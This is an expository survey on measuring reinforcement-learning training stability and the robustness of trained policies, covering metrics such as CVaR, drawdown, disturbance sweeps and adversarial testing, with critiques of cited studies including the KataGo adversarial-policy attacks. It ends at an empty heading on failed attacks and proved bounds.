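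Taking differences is one of two common ways to remove a trend. It suits a series in which random shocks accumulate, as in a random walk. If a series fluctuates around a fixed path, it is better to estimate the path and subtract it. Chan and colleagues argue that training curves behave more like accumulated shocks, citing a standard statistical test on their Atari runs. The test rejected the hypothesis of accumulating shocks for 72 percent of the raw curves and 92 percent of the differenced ones. This is weaker support than they suggest, because the test rejected accumulation for most of the raw curves. Where a curve does fluctuate around a fixed path, differencing adds noise, since each change contains the random errors of two scores. Its practical advantage is that it has no settings to adjust.

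Dispersion across time does not measure the level or direction of the curve. A score that falls by 5 at every evaluation has a dispersion of zero, and so does a score that stays at its minimum. In the cyber-defence experiments, for example, one reward function penalised the agent only when the attacker held every computer in the network. Training with this reward on a network of 50 computers showed zero dispersion, yet the resulting agents averaged −19.72 on the separate score, where the best possible result was −0.90. An agent can keep a perfect reward by saving a single computer, even while the attacker holds many of the others. Bates and colleagues also calculated the dispersion from the average curve of 25 runs. Averaging flattens swings that occur at different times in different runs, so their figures probably understate how unsteady a single run was.

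To compare algorithms on a common scale, Chan and colleagues divide their training metrics by the range of performance, from the starting score to the 95th percentile. For the invented curve, this range is about 88, so the IQR of 35 becomes 0.40. But if an agent barely improves, the range is close to zero and the rescaled figure can become very large.

The IQR also ignores the lowest quarter of the changes, so a rare collapse may not affect it at all. To capture such events, Chan and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the mean of the worst stated fraction α of outcomes:

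$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X\le q_{\alpha}(X)\big]$$

Here $q_{\alpha}(X)$ is the α-quantile, the value that cuts off the worst fraction α. *Short-term risk across time* is the CVaR of the changes between evaluations, each divided by the time elapsed. If that time is one unit and α is about 0.2, the metric averages the two worst of the nine changes in the invented curve. Both are −10, so the short-term risk is −10.

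*Long-term risk across time* is the CVaR of the drawdown, which is the drop from the best score so far:

$$D_t=R_t-\max_{s\le t}R_s$$

At the seventh evaluation, the drawdown is 50 − 80 = −30. The two worst drawdowns are −30 and −20, which average −25. The invented run lost 30 points in three steps of 10. A run that alternates between 80 and 70 also has worst changes of −10, but its drawdown never goes below −10. Only the drawdown-based risk metric therefore distinguishes a slow decline from a harmless fluctuation.

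Drawdown also has weaknesses. An agent that never learns has almost no drawdown, because its score never rises far enough to fall much. One lucky evaluation can set a false peak that makes later, ordinary scores look like a decline. The result also depends on how often the agent is evaluated. If the engineer had scored the invented run only at the odd-numbered evaluations, she would have recorded 0, 60, 70, 50 and 90. She would have missed the peak of 80, and the deepest drawdown would have been −20 instead of −30.

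For this reason, Chan and colleagues compare long-term risk only between experiments with the same interval. They expect a different interval to make their other metrics more or less noisy without biasing them, as long as performance has no cycles. But this does not hold for every curve. Suppose a policy has stopped changing and each score is 80 plus an independent random error. The typical change between evaluations is the same size whether they are 1,000 or 10,000 steps apart, so dividing by the interval makes short-term risk ten times larger for the shorter interval. It is safer to keep the interval, window size and run length the same across experiments for every metric.

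### Differences between runs

The other two metrics compare separate runs of the same algorithm. *Dispersion across runs* is the IQR of the runs' scores at the same point in training:

$$\text{Dispersion across runs at }t=\mathrm{IQR}\big(\tilde R_t^{(1)},\ldots,\tilde R_t^{(n)}\big)$$

The tilde means the engineer has first smoothed each curve with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations. Without smoothing, two runs that both swing between 60 and 80 at different times could appear 20 points apart at one evaluation, although they perform equally well on average. Dispersion across time already measures those swings. To summarize the results in a few figures, Chan and colleagues suggest averaging them within the beginning, middle and end of training.

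*Risk across runs* is the CVaR of the final scores of all runs:

$$\text{Risk across runs}=\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(R_{\text{final}}^{(1)},\ldots,R_{\text{final}}^{(n)}\big)$$

Suppose ten cart-pole runs end with eight scores of 500, one of 450 and one of 60. The IQR is zero because the middle half of the scores are identical. The CVaR of the worst 20 percent is (60 + 450)/2 = 255, which reflects the runs that went badly. With only five runs, the worst 20 percent is a single run, so its result may be mostly luck.

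Risk across runs can be an internal or an external measure, depending on where the final scores come from. If they come from the exploring agents, they are the last points of the training record, and the measure is internal. If the engineer freezes the ten final policies and tests each one, the same formula gives an external measure of those policies under nominal conditions. Either way, the measure reflects only the end of training, so a run that collapsed halfway and recovered counts as a success.

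Both metrics also depend on what differed between the runs. Chan and colleagues list the random seeds of the agent and the environment, implementation details, and hyperparameters as possible differences. Mecanna, Loisy and Eloy (2025), in *A critical assessment of reinforcement learning methods for microswimmer navigation*, trained each of three algorithms with ten seeds to steer a tiny swimmer through moving fluid. They had first tuned the hyperparameters by hand, and they report that performance was highly sensitive to some of them. Their ten seeds show how much performance varies by chance at tuned settings, but not how often training would fail with settings taken from another task.

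An algorithm can fail in the same way on every run, so low variation between runs is not evidence of good performance. Chan and colleagues therefore reported median performance alongside the reliability metrics, and found that the algorithms with the best medians were not always the most reliable.

### Speed, area and the size of jumps

Many papers measure how quickly an agent learns by the time it takes to reach a threshold *c*:

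$$T_c=\min\{t: R_t\ge c\}$$

With a threshold of 75, the invented run succeeds at the fourth evaluation, then falls below 75 and does not return until the eighth. An engineer who stopped training at the first success would have had a score of 80 but no warning that it was temporary. It is therefore also useful to report the time after which the score stays above the threshold until the end of the run.

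Another problem is that runs that never reach the threshold have no time to include in the average. If nine runs reach a threshold of 75 after 40,000 steps and the tenth never does, the average over the successful runs is 40,000 steps, which leaves out the failure. A report therefore has to give the share of successful runs along with the average.

The area under the training curve avoids the choice of a threshold by adding up performance over the whole run:

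$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^T R(t)\,dt$$

If straight lines connect the ten invented scores, the area under them is 557.5 over nine intervals, or about 62 per interval. A large area means that the agent scored well during training, which matters if it learns while in use. But the area doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell, because the same scores in reverse, starting at 85 and ending at 0, would have the same area.

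Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, used the area to compare training under two conditions. They trained traffic-light controllers in simulated street networks, either in normal traffic or with two random incidents per episode that blocked lanes. Their score was average travel time, so a smaller area is better. As a measure of robustness, they took the relative difference between the two areas:

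$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{incidents}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{normal}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{normal}}}$$

The result depends on how well training went in normal traffic. On a network of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, a controller called MPLight had an area 10.6 percent smaller with incidents that blocked lanes than without them. This was because training in normal traffic had gone badly, with a final travel time about three times the best one, which inflated the area in the denominator. The controller's best travel time, averaged over ten consecutive episodes, was still worse with incidents, rising from 285 to 307 seconds.

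Nguyen and colleagues also propose a *learning stability index*, which is the mean squared change in performance from one episode to the next:

$$\mathrm{LSI}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(I_t-I_{t-1})^2$$

$I_t$ is the performance in episode *t*, and a lower index is meant to indicate more stable learning. Squaring makes one large jump count for more than several small ones. It also removes the sign, so an improvement raises the index as much as an equally large decline. For the invented curve, the squared changes add up to 3,375 and the index is 375. Gains account for 3,050 of that total, or 90 percent, so the run looks unstable by this measure mainly because it learned quickly.

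The index can also fall while a controller gets worse. Nguyen and colleagues trained IDQN, a method in which each junction learns independently, on a Cologne network with three junctions. Adding incidents reduced its index from 7,776 to 114, which corresponds to a typical change of 11 seconds per episode instead of 88, but its best travel time rose from 92 to 150 seconds. According to their other metrics, travel times in the training with incidents were longer at the end than at the start, and more than twice as long as the best. The controller had deteriorated without large jumps in travel time, so the low index made it look stable.

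### Peaks, late scores and relative stability

An agent can reach a high score and then lose it, so papers that report only the best score can make training look more successful than it was. In *RHYVE*, Wu and colleagues measured both the peak score and the score at the end of training. Their main task was FrankaCabinet, in which a simulated robot arm must manipulate a cabinet and success is rare at first. Some agents warmed up on an easier reward that gave frequent feedback, then switched to one that reflected the real task. The scores below are averages over eight seeds.

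| Training method | Peak score | Final score | Mean of last five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 0.215 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Short warm-up, abrupt switch | 0.389 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Long warm-up, abrupt switch | 0.233 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Short warm-up, smoothed switch | 0.314 | 0.036 | 0.037 |

The smoothed switch has the second-highest peak score, but its final score is less than half that of the long warm-up. Choosing between these two methods by peak score would favor the one that retained less of what it learned. A single final score may be unusually high or low, so it is useful to report the mean of the last five scores as well. For each method, this mean is close to the final score, which indicates that the low final scores were not just bad luck at the last evaluation.

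Wu and colleagues also classify a run as collapsed if its best score is at least $\tau_{\text{best}}$ and the mean of its last five scores is at most $\tau_{\text{tail}}$. The first condition excludes runs that never learned anything. The researcher chooses both thresholds for each task, so she should set them before seeing the results.

Peak scores tend to be too high even when performance doesn't collapse. The highest of 200 noisy scores is usually higher than the highest of 20, even if the policy is no better, so some gap between peak and final scores is normal. Peak scores also can't be used to rank methods that all reach the maximum, as on a ball-balancing task in the same study, where every method peaked at 499.

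A late collapse matters less if the engineer saved copies of the policy during training, because she can install one from before the collapse. Nguyen and colleagues similarly selected policies for testing by their best ten consecutive training episodes. The engineer then has to test the saved copy again, because the scores that led her to choose it were partly luck. If a system keeps learning in service, a collapse harms its performance until someone notices the decline and restores an earlier version.

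Ororbia and Mali (2022), in *Active Predicting Coding*, condense late-training behaviour into one number, *relative stability*:

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{\bar W_i-\max(W)}{\max(W)}\right|$$

*W* contains the returns of the last *K* episodes, with *K* set to 100, and $\bar W_i$ is a rolling average over 100 episodes. The metric measures how far the smoothed return stays from the best recent return, as a fraction of that best return, so zero means perfect stability.

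A uniformly poor agent can pass this test. If every episode has a return of 10, the relative stability is zero, even if much higher returns were possible. Ororbia and Mali warn about this and recommend reporting the average return as well. In their results for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent trained with a method called HER had a relative stability of 0.046, better than the 0.088 of their own agent, but its average return was 869, compared with 5,758 for theirs.

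Dividing by the best return causes further trouble when returns are negative or close to zero. On Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, the agent with the worst average return (−61.7) had the best relative stability, at 2.1. The agent with the best average return (−7.6) scored 15.0, probably because its best episodes were so close to zero that the denominator was tiny. Randomness in the environment also affects the score. If a frozen policy alternates between returns of 400 and 500, its smoothed return is 450 and its relative stability is 0.1, although it isn't learning or forgetting anything.

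### Measures that do not use reward

Every measure so far depends on scores, so none can detect a change in the policy that leaves the score unchanged. Policy entropy, one of the few exceptions in Pullum's census, measures how random the agent's choice of action is in a state *s*:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log_2\pi(a|s)$$

A cart-pole agent that pushes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If it chooses one side 99 percent of the time, its entropy is about 0.08 bits. Researchers usually average the entropy over many states and plot it during training. When the average falls and levels off, the agent has probably settled on its choices. Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning also track this average.

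Low entropy shows only that the agent chooses its actions with little randomness. An agent that always pushes the wrong way has zero entropy. If an agent switches from always pushing left to always pushing right, its entropy is zero both before and after the change. A fully trained policy can also have high entropy, because some algorithms encourage randomness. Soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the algorithms in Glossop's cart-pole benchmark, adds an entropy bonus to its objective, so its policy may still choose partly at random after training. Average entropy also depends on which states are measured. As the cart-pole agent improves, it spends more time near the upright position, where the choice between left and right may be less clear, so its average entropy can rise even if its policy is no more random in any given state. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of states avoids this problem. Beylier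 and colleagues similarly used fixed inputs to compare attention profiles.

Weight change measures how much the network's parameters θ move between two checkpoints, usually relative to their size:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert}{\lVert\theta_k\rVert}$$

When the weights change less and less between checkpoints, learning can be coming to an end, but the cause can also be that many training programs gradually reduce the size of each update, whether or not the policy is any good. The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of its effect. In a common type of network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can leave every output the same, while a tiny change can reverse a decision between two actions that the policy rated almost equally. A more direct check is to give both checkpoints the same thousand states and count how often their preferred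 actions differ.

Convergence rate describes how quickly learning settles. Researchers can calculate it from weights or value estimates, for example as the factor by which changes in them shrink from one update to the next. In practice, though, it may depend on performance. For example, Nguyen and colleagues define the convergence time $T_c$ as the number of episodes until travel time stays within a chosen distance of its final value. Their convergence rate is $1/T_c$ if the final travel time is better than the initial one and $-1/T_c$ if it is worse.

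This definition gives a convergence rate even when learning never settled, because every run is within any chosen distance of its final value at the last episode. MPLight trained for 100 episodes and had a convergence rate of −0.010 in several networks, which implies a convergence time of about 100 episodes. These runs came close to their final value only when training ended. Nguyen and colleagues state that lower values are better for all their learning metrics. That cannot be right for convergence rate, because a rate of 0.067 means convergence in about 15 episodes, a rate of 0.014 means about 71, and a negative rate means that performance got worse.

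Researchers commonly judged a system of many learning agents stable if the performance of the whole group improved and then levelled off. In a 2009 paper, Sherief Abdallah presented an experiment in which group performance looked stable while the agents' policies were still changing, and this hidden instability later caused a large drop in performance. He proposed a measure based on the agents' individual policies, which revealed the instability better than group performance did in his experiments.

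For example, two robots share the work of emptying a row of crates, and the team's score is the number of crates they empty per hour. At first each robot takes half of the crates. Over time one robot learns to take 60 percent, then 70, then 80. The team's score stays the same while that robot has spare capacity, but falls suddenly once it reaches its limit and crates pile up. Someone watching only the score would have no warning, but the robots' action probabilities would have been drifting for a long time.

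Entropy alone might miss some cases of this kind, because two robots that swap tasks completely can each have the same entropy before and after. A changing policy is also not always a problem, since agents may move between equally good ways of sharing the work without ever settling on one. Policy measures are most useful for showing where a flat reward curve needs a closer look.

### Testing under disturbance during training

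The engineer can track how robustness develops by repeating a disturbance test on copies of the policy saved during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated robots in *UACER*. Their method, UACER, is meant to stabilize adversarial methods such as RARL, in which learning is unstable because the adversary that pushes the robot keeps changing while the controller tries to adapt. UACER uses several networks to estimate the value of each action and combines their estimates, so an error in one has less effect.

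Training consisted of 200 rounds, in which the adversary and the controller took turns learning. Every five rounds, Wu and colleagues removed the adversary and tested the controller across a range of physical settings, such as different masses and amounts of friction. The average return over all settings was the robustness score for that point in training. They repeated the procedure with five seeds. They used these tests to check whether practice against pushes also helped with a different kind of disturbance.

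They then calculated the percentage drop in the robustness score from one test to the next and averaged these drops over training. The table compares UACER with the steadiest of five other methods on each task. Lower values mean steadier training.

| Task | UACER | Steadiest other method |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | 17.4% | 35.7% (QARL) |
| Two-legged walker, running | 1.7% | 3.2% (MixedNE-LD) |
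| One-legged hopper | 27.9% | 30.2% (RARL) |
| Running cheetah | 7.7% | 4.5% (SAC, trained without an adversary) |

UACER had the smallest average drop on three of the four tasks, though its lead on the hopper task was small compared with the variation between seeds. On the cheetah task it came fifth out of six methods, although Wu and colleagues describe it as comparable to the others. They also report that UACER reached the highest robustness scores on all four tasks, including the cheetah task, where its training was among the less steady.

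Percentages exaggerate drops from a low level. A 5-point fall counts as 50 percent from a score of 10, but less than 2 percent from a score of 300. This may explain part of the very high figures on the pole task, where rewards are sparse and one method had an average drop of 88 percent. The metric also compares only neighbouring tests, so it understates slow declines, as short-term risk does. If the invented curve recorded robustness scores, its four drops would average about 12 percent, even though the score fell by 37.5 percent between the fourth and seventh evaluations. The drawdown of the robustness scores would show that loss.

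Averaging over the physical settings can also hide a weakness. Suppose a cart-pole policy lasts 400 steps with a light, a medium and a heavy pole. Later in training, it lasts 500 steps with the light and medium poles but only 200 with the heavy one. The average is 400 both times, so the robustness curve stays flat while the policy loses half of its performance with the heavy pole. Plotting performance in the worst setting next to the average would show the loss.

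Repeated tests take a lot of computation. Forty tests per run, with 25 settings, ten rollouts per setting and five seeds, require 50,000 rollouts. The engineer can save time by testing fewer settings during training and keeping the full range for the final policy. She also needs some settings that she never uses during training. If she picks the checkpoint with the best robustness score, that score is likely to be too high, for the same reason that peak rewards are, and she needs a fresh test to measure how much of it was luck.

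## Measuring the trained policy

To measure how robust a finished policy is, an engineer should first decide on a rule for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and then freeze the checkpoint that the rule selects. Next, she should measure its returns under nominal conditions, then under disturbances of increasing strength, and finally search for the conditions in which the policy does worst. The rule comes first because disturbance results are no longer a fair test of a checkpoint if she used them to choose it.

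### Choosing and freezing a checkpoint

Suppose a training run leaves 20 checkpoints, each of which would keep the pole up for 300 steps on average with a noisy angle sensor. The engineer tests each one in a few noisy rollouts, so her averages have random errors with a standard deviation of, say, 20 steps. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 20 averages will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, at 337 steps. Reporting that figure would overstate the policy's robustness by 37 steps, even though she ran every test correctly. The overstatement grows if she compares more checkpoints or runs fewer rollouts of each.

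Testing the winner again with fresh noise removes this error, but the winner may still be better only under the conditions used in the test. For example, a checkpoint that does best with poles of 1.5 and 2 times the nominal mass may do badly at 1.75 times, and new rollouts at the same two masses would not show this. The final test therefore needs conditions that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

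One safe rule is to take the last checkpoint, although this gives a poor policy if training collapsed late. Another is to take the checkpoint with the best nominal return in separate test episodes. This works better when the engineer saves checkpoints often, so catching an unstable algorithm at its peak can take a lot of resources, as Chan and colleagues point out. She can also choose by robustness, as long as she reserves some disturbances for the final test.

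Choosing the best of several training runs has a similar effect. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, one of the adversarial methods in Glossop's cart-pole benchmark. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different seeds, but one of their tables compares only the best RARL policy with the best policy trained without an adversary. On a two-legged walking task, these had average scores of 5,854 and 5,418. This comparison is useful to an engineer who can train 50 policies and keep one, but it would mislead someone who trains only once, because Pinto and colleagues say that only a small fraction of runs on this task produce a stable walk. Their plots of all 50 policies, sorted from worst to best, are better evidence about the algorithm.

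To freeze a policy, the engineer has to fix everything that affects its actions, not just the network's weights. Many controllers rescale each sensor reading using a running average and spread. If these values keep updating during a noise test, the policy adapts to the noise and is no longer the one the engineer selected. The engineer must also decide whether the policy may still choose actions at random during the test, which should match how the policy will act once deployed. An agent trained with SAC, for example, samples its actions during training but can take the most likely one once deployed.

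### Repeated rollouts under nominal conditions

A frozen policy's return varies between rollouts even without a disturbance, so the engineer needs many rollouts. Chan and colleagues summarise the returns with the IQR and the CVaR across rollouts. They use the same formulas for training runs, but here all the returns come from one policy. They divide both metrics by the median return to compare policies whose returns differ in size.

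Suppose a policy has a return of 100 in nine rollouts and 0 in the tenth. The mean is 90. The 25th and 75th percentiles are both 100, so the IQR is 0. The worst tenth of the rollouts is the single failure, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is also 0, which here is the worst possible value. A policy that returns 90 every time has the same mean and IQR, but a CVaR of 90. The mean and IQR alone therefore cannot distinguish a dependable policy from one that fails completely in a tenth of its rollouts.

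Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, studied this variation in detail. They call it *policy reproducibility*, meaning how similar a policy's returns are when it runs many times. They measure it with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a return from the median return, and combine it with the mean in a *lower confidence bound* (LCB):

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}\big(|R_i-\mathrm{median}(R)|\big)\qquad \mathrm{LCB}=\text{mean return}-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{MAD}$$

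In this formula, the user chooses α, the number of points of mean return she would give up to reduce the MAD by one point. With α = 0, the LCB equals the mean.

Flageat and colleagues tested four algorithms on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah. SAC and TD3 both learn to estimate the value of actions. Evolution strategies (ES) instead try many randomly altered copies of the policy's weights and move the weights towards the copies that scored well. R-ES is a variant of ES that rewards both a high mean score and a small spread over 32 repeated trials. The team trained each algorithm with ten seeds and ran every final policy 256 times. All tests had random starting states, and most added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or policy weights. The table compares SAC and R-ES on the Ant.

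| Noise | SAC: mean return | SAC: MAD | R-ES: mean return | R-ES: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state only | 7,269 | 1.70 | 5,156 | 0.11 |
| Actions | 6,752 | 119.22 | 4,790 | 0.55 |
| Observations | −184 | 56.34 | 4,644 | 0.15 |
| Rewards | 8,116 | 78.34 | 5,345 | 0.10 |
| Policy weights | −537 | 1.74 | 6 | 0.00 |

R-ES had the smaller spread in every row, but SAC had the higher mean in three of the five. In the last row, with noise on the weights, R-ES was perfectly repeatable but earned hardly any reward, which shows that the MAD is useless by itself.

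The choice of α decides which algorithm wins. The figures in the table imply that R-ES overtakes SAC once α exceeds about 17 with noisy actions, or about 1,300 with noise only in the starting state. Flageat and colleagues also report scores at α = 2,000, where R-ES wins every row. But few engineers would give up 2,000 points of return to reduce a typical deviation by one point, so it is important to set α according to how much harm variation does in the application, before looking at the results.

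Flageat and colleagues write that evolution strategies were more reproducible under every kind of noise, which is true for the Ant but not for HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, ordinary ES had a larger MAD than TD3 in four of the five conditions. With noise on the weights, SAC had the smallest MAD of all. Training and testing used the same noise, so the experiments measure how repeatable a policy is under the conditions it trained for, not how it performs under new ones.

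The MAD, like the IQR, can miss rare failures. Flageat and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85 percent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. If the superb breakfasts are about equally good, the MAD and the IQR are both close to zero, because the median and the 25th percentile are both superb breakfasts. The LCB is then close to the mean even when α is fairly large. The CVaR of the worst 15 percent, however, would average only the mornings with burnt eggs. The CVaR or the failure rate is therefore a better measure of rare failures, while the MAD is suited to everyday variation.

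A policy's behaviour can also vary while its returns stay steady. A kitchen robot that takes a different path to the fridge each morning may earn the same reward every time and still bump into people who expect it to take the same path. To measure this variation, Flageat and colleagues describe each rollout by a few numbers, such as how long each of the Ant's feet touched the ground, and take the MAD of the distances between all pairs of rollouts. This is an odd choice, because if all rollouts were equally far apart, the MAD would be zero however much they differed. The median distance would be easier to interpret.

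### Disturbances of increasing strength

The engineer next picks one disturbance, such as noise on the angle sensor, and raises its strength in steps while keeping the policy frozen. This *disturbance sweep* shows where performance begins to fall and how steeply, which a test at a single strength cannot show. Here are the mean returns of two invented policies, P and Q, at four levels of noise. The retained share is the return as a percentage of the same policy's return at level 0.

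| Noise level | Return of P | Return of Q | Share retained by P | Share retained by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 84 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 50% | 94% |
| 3 | 10 | 70 | 10% | 82% |
| Mean of the four levels | 62.5 | 79.75 | | |

P has the higher return at levels 0 and 1, and Q at levels 2 and 3. If the returns change steadily between levels, the two curves cross at about level 1.2. An engineer who knows that her sensor never gets noisier than level 1 should install P, even though Q is better on most summaries of the whole sweep.

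The retained share measures how much of its nominal return a policy keeps, so Q scores higher even at level 1, where P still has the higher return. A policy with a return of 10 at every level would retain 100 percent and score higher than both, so the nominal return has to appear next to the retained share.

The grid mean, which is the average over all tested levels, is 79.75 for Q and 62.5 for P. It weights the levels equally, which assumes the policy will spend a quarter of its time at each. If the sensor is instead at level 0 for 70 percent of the time, level 1 for 20 percent, level 2 for 8 percent and level 3 for 2 percent, the weighted means are 92.2 for P and 84.1 for Q, and the ranking reverses. An unweighted grid mean also depends on which levels the engineer tested, and P would have had the higher mean if she had tested only levels 0 and 1.

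The worst-case return in the sweep is 10 for P and 70 for Q. This is the right summary when even a rare spell of heavy noise could wreck the machine. Often the engineer has a required return instead, and can report the strongest disturbance at which the policy still meets it. If the required return is 75, P meets it up to level 1 and Q up to level 2. If it is 90, P still meets it up to level 1, but Q falls short even without noise.

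All these summaries use mean returns, so they can hide rare failures within a level. P's mean return of 90 at level 1 could come from nine perfect rollouts and one total failure. To help detect such failures, the engineer can plot the CVaR at each level along with the mean.

### A sweep on low-precision controllers

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, ran a sweep on controllers for small, cheap chips. A standard policy network stores its weights as 32-bit numbers, which need more memory and power than these chips can provide. Kresse and Lampert trained networks whose weights and internal signals have only 2 or 3 bits, so each can take only four or eight values. They used SAC on five simulated robots and trained ten models of each kind with different seeds.

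They chose a design for each robot before testing it with noise, so the selection could not inflate the design's apparent robustness. They first looked for the lowest precision at which the mean nominal return stayed within one standard deviation of the full-precision mean, then reduced the network size and the precision of the sensor readings by the same criterion. However, the criterion is loose. On the Hopper robot, the full-precision models averaged about 2,700 with a standard deviation of about 700, so a design that averaged 2,000 would have counted as a match.

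Kresse and Lampert added independent Gaussian noise to every sensor reading at every step, raising its standard deviation σ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They had already rescaled the readings to a common range, and they kept the rescaling values fixed during tests. At each noise level, they ran each of the ten models for ten episodes and compared the average return with that of the full-precision models. The low-precision policies matched or outperformed the full-precision ones at the higher noise levels on all five tasks.

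They offer two explanations. Rounding the readings may filter out small errors and force the policy to behave similarly for neighbouring values. It may also make training noisier, which would make the network less likely to rely on fine details. The filtering explanation fits some robots better than others. The chosen designs for Ant and Walker2d round each reading to one of eight values, which could filter out a good deal of noise. The HalfCheetah design uses 256 values, so its rounding steps are probably much smaller than most of the noise. One could separate the explanations by rounding the inputs of a finished full-precision policy and repeating the sweep. If that policy became as tolerant of noise as the low-precision one, filtering alone would be enough to explain the tolerance.

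Because the sweep covers ten models per design, it supports a claim about a training method, but only for noise that is independent from step to step. Testing a constant sensor error would require a separate sweep. Kresse and Lampert tested only in simulation and warn that real sensor noise can be harder to handle.

### Searching for the worst case

Random noise rarely disturbs a policy when it is most vulnerable. In adversarial testing, the engineer or a program searches for the disturbance that does the most damage within stated limits. For the cart-pole task, the limit might be an error of one degree in the angle reading, and the search would try to find the sequence of errors that makes the pole fall soonest.

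Many attacks of this kind falsify the policy's observations. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, attacked a trained agent that recommends actions to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power network. Their attacks changed only the measurements that the agent received, while the network itself stayed as it was. One attack estimates how sensitive the agent is to each measurement:

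$$g_i(s)\approx\frac{L(s+0.01\,e_i)-L(s-0.01\,e_i)}{0.02}$$

Here *L* is the agent's score for the action it would normally choose, and $e_i$ means that only measurement *i* changes. The attacker nudges each measurement up and down, observes how the score changes, and shifts all the measurements in the direction that lowers it. The attacker repeats this several times but never moves a measurement by more than 10 percent. The method does not require access to the network's weights.

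Tjhay and colleagues compared this gradient attack with random faults, such as missing or wrong measurements, and with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere. They averaged the results over 35 episodes, each lasting up to four weeks (8,064 five-minute steps). Under the gradient attack and nearly all levels of random faults, the agent kept more than 90 percent of its usual reward and survival time. Under the trained attacker, it kept less than 30 percent of both, a weakness that testing with the gradient attack alone would have missed.

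Part of this difference arises because the trained attacker could also replace measurements with zero or a very large number, which the gradient attack could not do. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from better timing and how much from larger errors. To compare two search methods fairly, the engineer has to give them the same limits and a similar number of attempts.

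A trained adversary can also act on the environment rather than on the observations. Pinto and colleagues used such adversaries both in training and in testing, where they froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. On their version of the cart-pole task, the adversary learned to push a leaning pole further in the direction of its lean. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under it. RARL controllers withstood these attacks better than ordinary ones, partly because they had trained against adversaries of the same kind.

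In the best-known result of this kind, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze KataGo and trained an opponent against it. The opponent could only make legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights and would have lost every game, so it first played old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

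The first opponent to succeed tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another opponent, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The ring attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7 percent) when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

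An opponent's wins would not reveal a particular weakness in KataGo if the opponent were simply a better Go player. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by showing that their opponent loses to human amateurs and used less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. It wins only by exploiting a specific flaw. Human experts could learn the ring attack and use it to beat KataGo and other strong programs.

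KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training data. *Beyond the Board*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports that the December 2023 version resisted the original attack. A newly trained opponent still won 65 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 27 percent when it searched 65,536. In the latest follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions from the ring attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but new opponents reliably beat every defended version. The 2024 preprint of that paper reports that one defeated attacker won again, with almost the same strategy, after further training that used 8 percent of the computing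 power spent on the defence.

Testing a policy only with the attack it was trained against provides little evidence of its robustness. The attacker must also have a chance to adapt. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning models, describes the same problem with image classifiers, where each new defence prompted an attack that got around it. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests one reason. In Atari games, policies trained to be robust were still sensitive to changes, but in different directions from ordinary policies, and their sensitivity fluctuated far more over time.

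An engineer can search for a policy's failures without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a team of agents does badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a collection of varied cases and repeatedly alters them, saving the most damaging case of each type. For the cart-pole task, the types could be combinations of starting angle and cart position, and the result would be a map of the states from which the policy fails. Such a map helps an engineer repair the policy more than a single worst case does. MADRID needs no gradients or training, so it also works on policies whose internal design is unknown.

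Any search that tries thousands of cases will pick out some that failed by bad luck, just as choosing the best of many checkpoints favours good luck. The engineer should rerun each failure with new random seeds before she reports it, and she should say how likely the disturbance is. A hostile person may well use the ring attack on KataGo, but a failure that requires 50 precisely timed sensor errors may never occur in service, because a worn sensor's errors aren't chosen to cause failure.

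### Failed attacks and proved bounds

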